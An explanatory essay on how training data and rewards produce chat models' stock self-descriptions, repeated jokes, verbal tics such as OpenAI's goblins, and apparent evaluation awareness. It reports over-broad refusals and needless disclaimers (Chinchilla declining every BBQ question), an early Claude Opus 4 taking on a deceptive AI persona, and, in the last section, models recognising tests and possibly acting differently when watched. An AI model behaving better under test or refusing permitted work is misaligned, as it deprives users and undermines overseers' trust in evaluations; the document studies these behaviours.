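*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one such addition to the SFT data. The developers wrote answers by hand for 24 "hardcoded" prompts and repeated them to make 240 of the 939,344 training examples, or about one in 3,900. Training went through the data twice, so it used each hardcoded prompt an average of 20 times.

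In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) count 220 prompts in the same dataset that teach the model who it is, probably the hardcoded prompts. The developers removed examples containing certain keywords, which made some of the final counts slightly lower than the reported ones. Losing two of the 24 prompts and their copies would account for the difference.

Newer models may need even fewer examples. *Alignment Pretraining* lists a "hardcoded" set of 69 examples among the 2.1 million in Olmo 3's SFT data, or about one in 30,000. If this set also contains identity answers, as its name suggests, a tiny share of the data addresses something users often ask about.

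### Why the sentences spread

Tülu 3 learned the answers too broadly. Murray and colleagues found that it sometimes said Ai2 had made other companies' language models. Llama 3.1, which Tülu 3 is built on, was pretrained on text up to December 2023, months after Anthropic announced Claude, so ignorance of those models is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

To find the source, the researchers built a tool that works backwards from an odd reply. A language model first lists ten features of each question and ten of each answer in the training data. The tool then finds the 1,000 answer features most similar to the fault in the odd reply and counts which kinds of question they came with. For the false claims about Ai2, 212 of the 1,000 came with questions about who created an AI model, a large share given that the dataset had only about 220 identity prompts.

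All those prompts were about Tülu 3. A model can fit them by learning that Ai2 made Tülu 3, or by learning to answer "Ai2" whenever it is asked who made a chatbot. Examples about chatbots from other makers would distinguish the two, but the developers had filtered out existing replies that contained information about models or their makers, presumably to stop Tülu 3 from claiming to be someone else's model. The filter may also have removed examples that would have taught it when "Ai2" is the wrong answer.

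A match between a habit and some training data doesn't prove that the data caused the habit. Murray and colleagues tested whether it did for a similar pattern. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct a false belief about an invention, for instance by telling a user that James Watt did not invent the airplane. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers trained models with fewer of these corrections, or added examples that confirmed true claims, the models denied fewer true claims and still rejected over 90% of the false ones.

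Disclaimers can spread in the same way. Suppose that three demonstrations answer the questions "Do you get lonely?", "What do you think of the death penalty?" and "Do you have a favourite song?", and that each answer begins "As an AI, I don't have personal feelings or opinions." The model could learn to use the sentence when someone asks about its inner life, or whenever a question contains the word "you". Both patterns predict the demonstrations equally well, but the second would also produce an unnecessary disclaimer in response to "Which bread do you think freezes best?" The model could learn the difference from a demonstration that answers such a question plainly, but Sparrow's sample answer about the Nobel Prize taught the opposite.

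Glaese and colleagues saw a cautious answer spread to every question in a test. They gave the sample conversation to Chinchilla, the language model on which they built Sparrow, and tested it on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. The model declined to answer any of them, including those with a clear answer in the accompanying text. The researchers attribute this to the sample conversation, which encouraged the model to abstain, and they got usable answers only after adding a few correctly answered BBQ questions.

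Uneven penalties can make a disclaimer more common still. Suppose that leaving out a required disclaimer costs the model 1 point of reward, while adding an unnecessary one costs only 0.05, because annotators find it mildly tiresome. If p is the probability that a question requires the disclaimer, the average costs are:

> leaving it out: p
>
> putting it in: 0.05 × (1 − p)

Including the disclaimer carries a lower expected penalty whenever p, the chance that it is needed, is above 0.05 / 1.05, or about 5%. Training with these invented penalties would favour a disclaimer even on questions with only a 10% chance of needing one, and nine in ten of those disclaimers would be useless. Sparrow's real reward also included some terms that discouraged disclaimers, such as a small penalty for every token and rules against repetition and straying from the topic.

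### How self-descriptions travel between companies

Developers often train on replies written by another company's model, and those replies can include that model's descriptions of itself. Tülu 3's SFT data includes 100,000 prompts from real users' conversations with GPT-4. *Olmo 3* reports that the model's developers replaced replies by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1, so the text still came from OpenAI's models.

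Developers know about the risk. OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers not to paste in unedited text from ChatGPT, and Tülu 3's developers searched their data for keywords such as "OpenAI". But a search for company names would catch "I was trained by OpenAI" and miss "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", which can pass from one company's model to another's without any sign of its origin.

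Cases where a model gives the wrong name for itself are easier to detect. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked 27 language models questions such as "Who are you?" and found that seven of them (26%) misidentified themselves.

In one well-known case, Spark, a model from the Chinese speech-technology company iFlytek, appeared to accept that OpenAI had developed it. When the user asked for details of its programming interface, it gave a link to OpenAI's developer site. Some people suspected that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this and said that widely used training data contains such links, so models from different companies can give similar answers. The company had fixed the problem by the time Li and colleagues tested Spark.

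The researchers' results partly support iFlytek's denial. They compared the models' outputs and found that versions of the same model resembled each other, while the confused models wrote quite differently from the models they claimed to be. They ruled out copying and concluded that the models had hallucinated, or made up, the claim. The comparison is good evidence against a renamed copy of ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence against training on some of ChatGPT's replies, because a few thousand of them could teach a model to name OpenAI without making the rest of its writing resemble ChatGPT's. Hallucination also doesn't explain why the models so often named a real competitor as their maker.

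Some of the other cases that Li and colleagues collected probably have different causes. GPT-4 identified itself as GPT-3, perhaps because most of its pretraining text predated its release. Google's Gemini Pro claimed to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese. Chinese web text may mention Wenxin more than Gemini, and Google may have written fewer identity answers in Chinese than in English, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

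*STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts to test whether models would misstate their identity. Models that named the wrong company mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Developers may be training on replies from those companies' models, but it is equally possible that the web contains more text about those companies than about their smaller rivals, which would make their names the most likely continuation of "I was made by".

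A model can also pick up a self-description from its developer's own research. Willison, in *31 posts tagged “ai-personality”*, quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. An early version of the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from one of the company's earlier studies. Anthropic had published transcripts from that study and thought the model had probably trained on them.

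### What developers now tell models to say

DeepMind's rules for Sparrow would produce a flat denial of feelings, and some people in the industry still want that. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote in August 2025 that an AI should present itself only as an AI and should not claim to have experiences or emotions. He feared that people would come to believe that AIs are conscious and campaign for their rights. Like DeepMind's rules, his proposal is based on how such claims might affect people.

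Anthropic takes a different position in its constitution for Claude. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the version published in January 2026 moved away from training Claude to follow a simple list of principles. In the section on Claude's nature, Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude might have some kind of consciousness or moral status, now or in the future. According to The Decoder, the company says it is not sure "whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally, but that the question deserves caution.

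This uncertainty also appears in training material. Willison reports that the "soul document" Claude models described in late 2025 was an earlier version of the constitution, and that Anthropic had used it in Claude's supervised training. If Claude tells a user that it doesn't know whether it is conscious, its answer matches what Anthropic wrote, just as Sparrow's denial matched DeepMind's rules. A model can learn either a flat denial or an open-minded answer from text, though the open-minded one may sound more thoughtful.

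OpenAI also has a public document for this purpose, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior" and presents it as part of making AI that people can understand and help shape. Such documents help trace self-descriptions because anyone can compare a model's account of itself with what the company wanted it to say. If the two match closely, training is the first explanation to consider.

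A standard denial of having opinions can also lead a model to adopt someone else's. In July 2025, xAI reported a problem with Grok 4 in a statement that Willison quotes. When someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion but that it was xAI's model, so it searched for what the company or its founder, Elon Musk, had said on the subject. xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok to give its own reasoned perspective.

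According to the same statement, Grok had no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched the web and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI gave Grok new instructions to rely on the identity it already had and to distrust what other sources said about it.

### What a self-description is evidence of

Whether a trained denial of feelings is evidence that a model has none depends on how likely the denial would be in either case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

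> new odds of feelings = old odds × P(denial if it has feelings) / P(denial if it has none)

Suppose that training makes a model deny feelings 99% of the time if it has none, and 97% of the time if it has some. A denial then multiplies the odds that the model has feelings by 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98, which barely changes them. The same reasoning applies to a model trained to claim feelings, since it would make the claim whether or not it was true.

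A model trained to deny feelings isn't repeating that training when it says it is sad, but it may be imitating the people who wrote its pretraining text, who describe their feelings constantly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 imitated human writers in this way when it wrote of "our ancestors". In DeepMind's ratings, the model being rated broke the rule against claiming feelings or opinions 41% of the time when annotators were trying to make it do so. Those claims show that persistent users could overcome the training, but they are little evidence of what the model felt.

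It helps to separate three things that can all look like self-knowledge in a transcript.

| Type of statement | Example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A correct fact that the model was taught | Tülu 3 names Ai2 as its maker | Different identity answers in the training data |
| A stock sentence | "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" | Different demonstrations or rewards |
| A report that depends on the model's internal state | A correct answer about a change that researchers have just made inside the model | A different internal state, with the same training |

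Tülu 3 names its maker correctly because its developers wrote the right name in the answers. If they had written another company's name, the model would presumably give it just as fluently. People have to keep such facts up to date. Sparrow's sample conversation without web search includes a statement that the model doesn't know what day it is. The version with search includes the date, so the team removed that statement from the corresponding answer, where it would have been false.

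A statement can belong to two of these types, as "I don't have a body" is both a stock sentence and, for a chatbot, a fact. Even a long, detailed self-description can be recited from memory. Before Anthropic published its constitution, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to produce the soul document. He generated one response ten times and saw no difference except a missing parenthesis. The text contained true information about Claude's training that was unpublished at the time, but its near-perfect repetition suggests that Claude was reciting memorised words rather than examining itself.

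Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, accept that current models' statements about their inner states are unreliable, but think better training could make them useful. Asking is the main way to find out whether a person is in pain, so they consider it worth trying to make the same method work for AI. They propose training a model to answer many questions about itself whose answers researchers already know, while avoiding or limiting training that rewards a particular account of its inner life. If the model became accurate on those questions, its answers to questions they can't check might deserve more weight.

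Researchers can check a model's answer to "Who made you?", but the model can memorise that answer. A better question would be "If I showed you these two poems, which would you choose?", because the answer isn't in any training document and researchers can check it by showing the model the poems later in a separate conversation. The model might still predict its choice from general knowledge of what chat models tend to like. To test for this, researchers could ask a second model to predict the first one's choices. If the second model does equally well, the first model's accuracy isn't evidence that it has special access to itself.

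Limiting biased training would be difficult. A developer would have to drop both rules like Sparrow's and passages that encourage uncertainty. Even then, the base model may already have picked up the usual denials from chatbots' replies in its pretraining text. Removing the rules to get more informative answers would also put users at risk if people do come to rely too much on machines that claim feelings.

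Perez and Long suggest several ways to check whether their training has worked, one of which is to see whether a model gives the same account in different contexts and whether similar models agree. Inconsistent answers would be a good reason for doubt, but consistent ones prove little, because a model can repeat a stock sentence in every context. Two models trained on the same replies may agree about their feelings because they learned the same sentences, just as they might both name OpenAI as their maker. Perez and Long also want to measure how confident a model is in its answers and how well those answers hold up under challenge. But training can produce firm answers too, as DeepMind's did when it cut violations to 8%.

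Their last suggestion, to compare self-reports with evidence from inside the model, addresses the problem more directly. Researchers can find a pattern of internal activity that goes with a topic, such as the sea, add that pattern while the model is working, and ask whether it notices anything unusual. The training is the same with and without the pattern, so a difference in the answers must come from the added pattern. If the model starts writing about waves, that shows only that the pattern affects its choice of words. It would be more informative if the model reported a change and named the topic before writing anything about the sea, and reported no change without the added pattern. Researchers would also need to check that the pattern doesn't make the model answer "yes" more often, for example by asking it unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no".

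Passing all these checks would show that some of a model's reports depend on its internal state. The same is true of many ordinary machines, such as a laptop that displays its own temperature. The checks would not show whether the model's state involves any feeling, and its answer to that question could still be a product of training.

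## Repeated jokes and playful asides

Chat models can repeat a joke as exactly as they repeat a statement about being an AI. In an early test, described in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes by repeatedly asking ChatGPT for one, using ten different wordings and starting a new conversation for each request. After they grouped small variations of the same pun, 25 jokes accounted for 917 of the 1,008, and the four most common made up about half.

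| Joke | Times told |
|---|---|
| "Why did the scarecrow win an award? Because he was outstanding in his field." | 140 |
| "Why did the tomato turn red? Because it saw the salad dressing." | 122 |
| "Why was the math book sad? Because it had too many problems." | 121 |
| "Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up everything!" | 119 |

A web search finds all 25 jokes word for word. Their counts were less even than they would have been if ChatGPT had picked at random from a list built in by OpenAI, a possibility the researchers had considered. ChatGPT also altered some jokes, not always well. In one reply, it spoiled an existing joke about a watch by having a man put his money in a blender because he wanted to make time fly.

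Jentzsch and Kersting presumed that the model had memorised the jokes it repeated most often during training, perhaps during RLHF. They couldn't check because they had no access to the model or its training data. Famous jokes appear all over the web, so the base model might have repeated the same ones, but no one was able to test it.

Newer chat models still produce some of the jokes that ChatGPT produced in January 2023. In the forum post *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, a user asked OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a funny joke, and all three gave the same one about atoms. When the user asked each model for five more, only one joke came up twice. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that these models could produce many jokes and kept giving the same one first.

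A much larger test, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), put 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, usually eight times each. The answer to "Name a tree" was "oak" 95% of the time, and the answer to a request for any word was "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. Newer models are not reliably more varied. Answers from successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more like those of other models, while Claude's became less like them with its fifth generation.

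### A preference for familiar text

One proposed cause is annotators' preference for familiar text, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They draw on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have encountered before, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. If these tendencies affect annotators' rankings, they will rank the most predictable of several equally good replies first slightly too often.

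The researchers write the reward for a reply y to a prompt x as

> r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p(y | x) + noise

Here r_true is how good the reply really is, and p(y | x) is the probability the base model assigns to it, which is used to measure how typical the text is. The number α is the strength of the bias toward typical text, and if it is zero, how typical the text is has no effect on the reward.

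RLHF multiplies a reply's old probability by exp(r / β), as described earlier. If the old probability is also p, the familiarity term contributes exp(α log p / β), which is the same as p raised to the power α/β. The result is

> new probability ∝ p^γ × exp(r_true / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only p^γ separates them. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so training favours the replies the base model already made most likely. The effect is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, except that it is part of the model and applies even when the user doesn't change the temperature.

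Suppose a base model produces one of 91 equally funny jokes 10% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the most common joke rises to 53% of replies. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, and its share reaches 92%. Researchers call this concentration on a few likely replies mode collapse, and it can happen even if no annotator finds the most common joke funnier than the rest.

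Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real data, using 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. Both replies in a pair had the same correctness rating. The reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base. Each estimate had a margin of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

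It is less certain that the ratings show a taste for familiarity. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and clear writing is probably also easier to predict. The test also used the average log probability per token, whereas the equation uses the log probability of the whole reply, so we can't put 0.57 into the formula for γ to calculate how much variety a real model loses. Surprise is also part of what makes a joke work, so an annotator who recognised the scarecrow joke might mark it down.

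### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is a varied list when the user asks for several jokes with probabilities, rather than the usual joke.

The researchers call this method verbalized sampling. In one example, they asked a model several times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In three replies to the ordinary prompt, a woman named Elara vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, the stories were about an email from a departing friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at his turntables.

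Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised an automatic measure of variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompting. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One reply per request | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

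For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list, and asking for probabilities as well added very little. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage from verbalized sampling on simple questions with many right answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers, a plain request for all of them reached 90% coverage, compared with 69% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. The theory about typical responses may still be right, since a request for a plain list also asks for more answers than the most typical one.

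Both results show that a model that keeps telling the same joke can still tell others. They are weaker evidence of why it prefers that joke, because asking for a longer list would produce more jokes whatever caused the repetition.

### Other causes of reduced variety

Zhang and colleagues' own results show that rankings can't be the only cause. They asked the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 for one poem at a time at different stages of training and measured the variety of the poems. Variety was 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. The first drop came before the model had trained on any rankings.

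Parikh's results point even more strongly to demonstrations. In three open training pipelines, SFT did more than any other single stage to move a model's answers towards those of other models, and later stages changed little. These results may differ from the poem results because the task called for one-word answers, which give preference training much less text to change.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, propose that supervised fine-tuning narrows a model's replies because the model neglects patterns that are rare in the demonstrations and forgets some of the range it acquired in pretraining. Their experiments confirmed that replies became less varied in several model families, and a modified training loss that addresses both problems restored some of the variety.

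SFT doesn't always reduce variety, because the demonstrations can be more varied than the model's earlier replies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared models' variety with a target and found that some models were too varied before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could bring variety closer to the target from either direction. If the demonstrations contain five jokes, the model is likely to tell few different jokes, but a broader set could teach it more.

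Word frequency is a less convincing explanation. In Parikh's vegetable category, 92% of the 828 answers were "carrot" and only 4 answers were "potato", although "potato" is the more common word in ordinary text. The most popular answer was also the most common word in just 14 of the 96 categories. This doesn't rule out typicality bias, which depends on how likely a word is after a particular request. A base model might well give "carrot" a higher probability than "potato" after "Name a vegetable".

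Some apparent sameness comes from how researchers measure it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave open-ended requests to 25 models, collected 50 replies from each and found that different models often produced very similar text. The 50 most similar replies to a request typically came from about eight models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this study judged similarity against replies to unrelated requests. Two poems about the sea will resemble each other more than either resembles a cake recipe, even if two people wrote them independently. A stricter comparison removed much, but not all, of the effect. Parikh's test avoids the problem by counting exact matches between single words, and Jentzsch and Kersting's repeated puns hardly need a similarity measure.

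### The goblins, step by step

Playful asides can repeat as well, and the references to goblins by OpenAI's models are the best-documented case. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes users who hadn't asked about goblins but received phrases such as "sensible little goblin" and the explanation "because ovens are filthy little goblins". In April 2026, OpenAI published its account of how the habit had grown.

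OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen both words a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming. It did not publish the underlying counts, so outsiders can't tell how many users would have noticed.

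Mentions of goblins increased again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that used a system prompt to make ChatGPT act as a playful and wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy replies were 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so an average Nerdy reply had about 78 times as many mentions as an average reply without the setting.

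The system prompt explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare replies that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to replies with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

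That could explain goblins in Nerdy replies, but other users were seeing them too. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions without it rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. To use invented numbers, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 10 to 20 mentions per 1,000 replies, the rate without it might double from 0.1 to 0.2. The second increase is far smaller in absolute terms, but users without the Nerdy setting received almost all of ChatGPT's replies.

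Besides the goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### How the habit got into the next model

The table lists the evidence for each link in OpenAI's feedback loop, which runs from a reward to a model's replies and then to new demonstrations.

| Link in the loop | Evidence that OpenAI reports |
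|---|---|
| The reward favours playful replies, some of which contain creatures | Higher scores for replies with creature words in 76.2% of datasets |
| The model writes about creatures more often | Mentions rose during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Some of these replies become demonstrations | GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many creature words |
| The next model uses the words even more readily | Mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting |

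OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Withdrawing a setting stops people from selecting its system prompt, but it doesn't remove old replies from the training data or undo the changes training has made to the model's parameters, which affect every reply. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the habit returned even though no user of that model could choose Nerdy.

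Suppose that in such a loop, reinforcement learning multiplies the rate of goblins by k, a share s of the next model's demonstrations comes from the resulting replies, and the other demonstrations contain no goblins. If SFT reproduces the frequencies in its data, each model's starting rate is s × k times the previous model's, so the habit grows if s × k is greater than 1. With k = 3 and s = 0.5, the starting rate rises by half in each generation. Removing the reward brings k down to 1, and the rate then halves in each generation instead of dropping to zero at once. OpenAI published neither number, and real training would be messier, but the example shows why developers also have to deal with the old replies.

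OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction never to talk about goblins or the other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that this instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

### What the goblin case establishes

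There is strong evidence that OpenAI's Nerdy reward favoured creature words, because OpenAI could inspect its own rewards and compare replies to the same task. Outsiders studying "delve" couldn't do this. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher replies with these words scored, though even a small advantage could have been enough to teach the model the habit.

There is less reason to blame annotators. Mother Jones attributes the episode to human evaluators ranking playful replies highly, but OpenAI doesn't mention human evaluators in its account. OpenAI says only that it designed the reward to encourage a personality, and doesn't specify whether people, a reward model or a chat model with written instructions produced the scores. Even if annotators were involved, they may have been judging playfulness in general, and OpenAI doesn't say that anyone asked for goblins.

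The spread to ordinary replies is inferred from two trends that rose together. Training on the Nerdy personality would produce this pattern, but so would another part of the training that encouraged whimsical metaphors everywhere. OpenAI would need to retrain the same model without the Nerdy reward and see whether goblins still increased in ordinary replies to separate the two explanations, and it reports no such experiment. It also doesn't trace the goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data to particular replies by earlier models, though its description of the loop implies that at least some came from them.

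OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may also predate its first measurement, and Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed creatures in ChatGPT's answers for at least a year. The Nerdy reward could then have strengthened an existing habit. All of the figures come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can check them against the training data. Still, OpenAI had little to gain from inventing a flaw in its own reward, and its explanation accounts for the concentration of creatures in Nerdy replies better than a general rise in the popularity of goblins would.

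### What a joke shows about a model's grasp of humour

Playful remarks and repeated jokes are weak evidence of a sense of humour. A model that calls an oven a goblin may do so because its training rewarded the word, and telling the scarecrow joke 140 times mainly shows that a model can recall it. The repetition doesn't show that the model fails to understand the joke, however. Jentzsch and Kersting point out that people also mostly tell jokes they have heard before.

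Explaining a joke is a harder test. Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT to explain the 25 jokes it told most often, and it explained 23 accurately. For example, it explained that the math book's "problems" could be exercises or troubles. But it described the chicken that crossed the playground "to get to the other slide" as a joke about a baseball slide, and missed the reference to the older joke about the road. It also explained a nonsensical joke, in which a cookie goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized", as a pun on "categorized". ChatGPT had apparently learned the form of a pun explanation and could produce one even for a joke that contained no pun.

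Puns are also a narrow sample of humour. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) tested explanations of 600 jokes of four types, from traditional puns to topical jokes, and concluded that earlier work on puns did not represent models' wider abilities. Most of the jokes were probably in the models' training data, but explanations of them were much less likely to be, so a good explanation in this test is better evidence of understanding than a good retelling.

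Jentzsch and Kersting tested whether ChatGPT could recognise jokes by rewriting the ones it told most often and asking it to classify each sentence. When they removed the pun but kept the question-and-answer form and the silly topic, ChatGPT still called nearly half of them jokes. When they kept the pun but turned the joke into a single statement, it missed about half. The form of a joke evidently affected ChatGPT's answers, but it never called a sentence a joke when only one of the three features remained.

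Stock formulas can also help models recognise puns. In the test data for *Pun Unintended* (2025), 171 of the 173 examples with formulas such as "Old … never die, they just …" were puns, so a model could do well on these by recognising the formula. Leaving them out reduced precision, the share of examples classified as puns that really were puns, by 2–6%, so the formulas explain only a small part of the models' success.

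Deciding whether something is funny may be harder for a model than spotting a pun. Without special training, the two models in *One Joke to Rule them All?* (2025) correctly labelled text "Funny" or "Not funny" only 40–56% of the time, about as often as by guessing. A model can also call something a joke just because it is out of place, which may be why Claude 3 Opus suggested that a sentence about pizza had been "inserted as a joke".

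In newer tests, models invent jokes and other models often judge them. In *HumorRank* (2026), two judges ranked nine joke-writing systems and agreed on the order of 34 of the 36 possible pairs, a rank correlation of 0.889. This agreement is useful, but two models with similar training could both favor the same weak jokes.

Human ratings are only a rough standard for checking model judges of humour. In *HumorGen* (2026), three evaluators compared 60 pairs of jokes, and all three agreed on 31.7% of the pairs. Random choices would have produced about 25%. The model judge matched the human consensus on 58.3% of the pairs. With so little agreement among people, a small lead on a humour leaderboard is very weak evidence that a model is funnier.

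*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) used Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. In the part of the test with pictures as prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 rated how funny the answers by people and models were.

| Type of answer | Average funniness |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trying to be funny | 2.76 |
| Highly rated human answers | 2.61 |
| Low-rated human answers | 2.44 |
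| Answers unrelated to the picture | 2.38 |
| GPT-4.1, being serious | 0.83 |

Claude easily separated jokes from serious answers. But it rated answers unrelated to the picture nearly as funny as low-rated answers that fit it, and only slightly less funny than the best human answers. It seems to have been much better at recognising jokes than at judging whether they worked. GPT-4.1's first place is therefore weak evidence that it was funnier than the people.

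Blind comparisons offer better evidence that models can write good jokes. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), which describes an entry in a humour-writing competition, cites a 2024 study by Tikhonov and Shtykovskiy that found machine-written jokes comparable in quality to human ones. That study used carefully designed prompts, some of which had the model brainstorm before writing. The competition entry also generates a wide range of candidates before choosing among them. If simply asked for a joke, the same kind of model might still have started with the joke about atoms.

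## When a model seems to notice it is being tested

Claude 3 Opus suggested that a sentence about pizza might be a joke or a test, and it was in fact a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. It matters because test results are misleading if a model behaves better in tests than with real users. Developers therefore want to know whether a remark like this one is a habit from training or a sign that the model can detect tests.

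### The pizza topping in the haystack

On the day Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Alex Albert, a prompt engineer at the company, posted a story from its internal testing, which VentureBeat reprinted. His team had given Claude 3 Opus a needle-in-a-haystack test. Testers hide one sentence, the needle, in a long collection of unrelated documents and ask a question that only this sentence can answer.

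The documents were about programming languages, startups and finding work you love. The needle was the statement that figs, prosciutto and goat cheese were the most delicious combination of pizza toppings, according to the International Pizza Connoisseurs Association. Opus quoted the sentence, which was all the test required. It then wrote that the sentence didn't fit the other topics and might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

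Albert wrote that he had never seen a language model do this, and called it "meta-awareness". He thought Opus had recognised that the needle was so out of place that this had to be an artificial test. He also concluded that the industry needed more realistic tests.

### Where the words could have come from

Jim Fan, a research scientist at Nvidia, thought people were reading too much into the remark. Marques reports in *Artificial intelligence Claude 3 recognizes that it is being tested* that Fan argued apparent self-awareness is pattern-matching to training data that people wrote. Fan compared it to the sophisticated answer GPT-4 gives to a personal question. An annotator probably wrote a similar answer or ranked one highly. Annotators who write a chat model's replies play the part of an AI, so they write what they find acceptable or interesting for an AI to say.

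Post-training can work this way, as Sparrow's trained denials of feelings show. Pointing out that a sentence looks out of place helps someone who relies on the document, and a wry aside about paying attention makes the reply more engaging. An annotator could easily prefer such a reply to a bare quotation. But Fan didn't cite a demonstration or ranking containing a remark like Opus's.

Post-training could also have produced the habit without an annotator writing or ranking the words. According to the description that Willison quotes, Claude wrote and ranked its own replies in Anthropic's character training, and the messages it replied to could include questions about Claude itself. If Claude ranked a curious, observant remark highly, the ranking partly reflected its own taste, though researchers had chosen the traits.

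Pretraining is another possible source. In Live Science's *Claude 3 Opus has stunned AI researchers with its intellect and 'self-awareness'*, Chris Russell of the Oxford Internet Institute said that people voice suspicion of a test when something seems too easy, so a model trained on human text will do it too. VentureBeat suggested that Opus might have learned about needle-in-a-haystack tests from its training data and matched the documents to that pattern. If so, the model would have recognised the test the way a student recognises a familiar type of exam question.

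The Decoder's *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots* instead attributed much of the behavior to the system prompt, which told Claude to answer questions about events as "a highly informed individual" in August 2023 would. The Decoder argued that this led the model to simulate a person's self-reflection. This explanation seems weak, because the line concerns how to handle dates and Albert's post doesn't mention using a system prompt. The Decoder also found that ChatGPT didn't talk like Claude when given the same prompt in the chat window. It attributed this to OpenAI's own instructions, but differences in training could also explain it.

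### What would separate a habit from an ability

Fan's and Albert's explanations could both be true. A child who learned to ask "Is this a trick question?" from an older sibling may still ask it only when the question is a trick. Russell granted that Opus had made its remark in the right context, although he saw no self-awareness in it. So finding the source of the words would not settle whether the model can detect tests. To settle that, researchers would need to look at when the remark appears and what else changes with it.

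| What to check | If the remark is only a learned phrase | If the model can also detect tests |
|---|---|---|
| How out of place the sentence is | The remark appears about as often when the sentence fits | The remark becomes rarer as the sentence fits better |
| New settings | It appears mainly in tasks like those in the training examples | It also appears in unfamiliar kinds of test |
| Rewording | It disappears when certain trigger words do | It persists while the situation still looks artificial |
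| Later behaviour | The model acts the same with or without it | The model may act differently once it suspects a test |
| Training without annotators' judgements | It has no particular reason to become more common | It can become more common if thinking about the grading helps the model score well |

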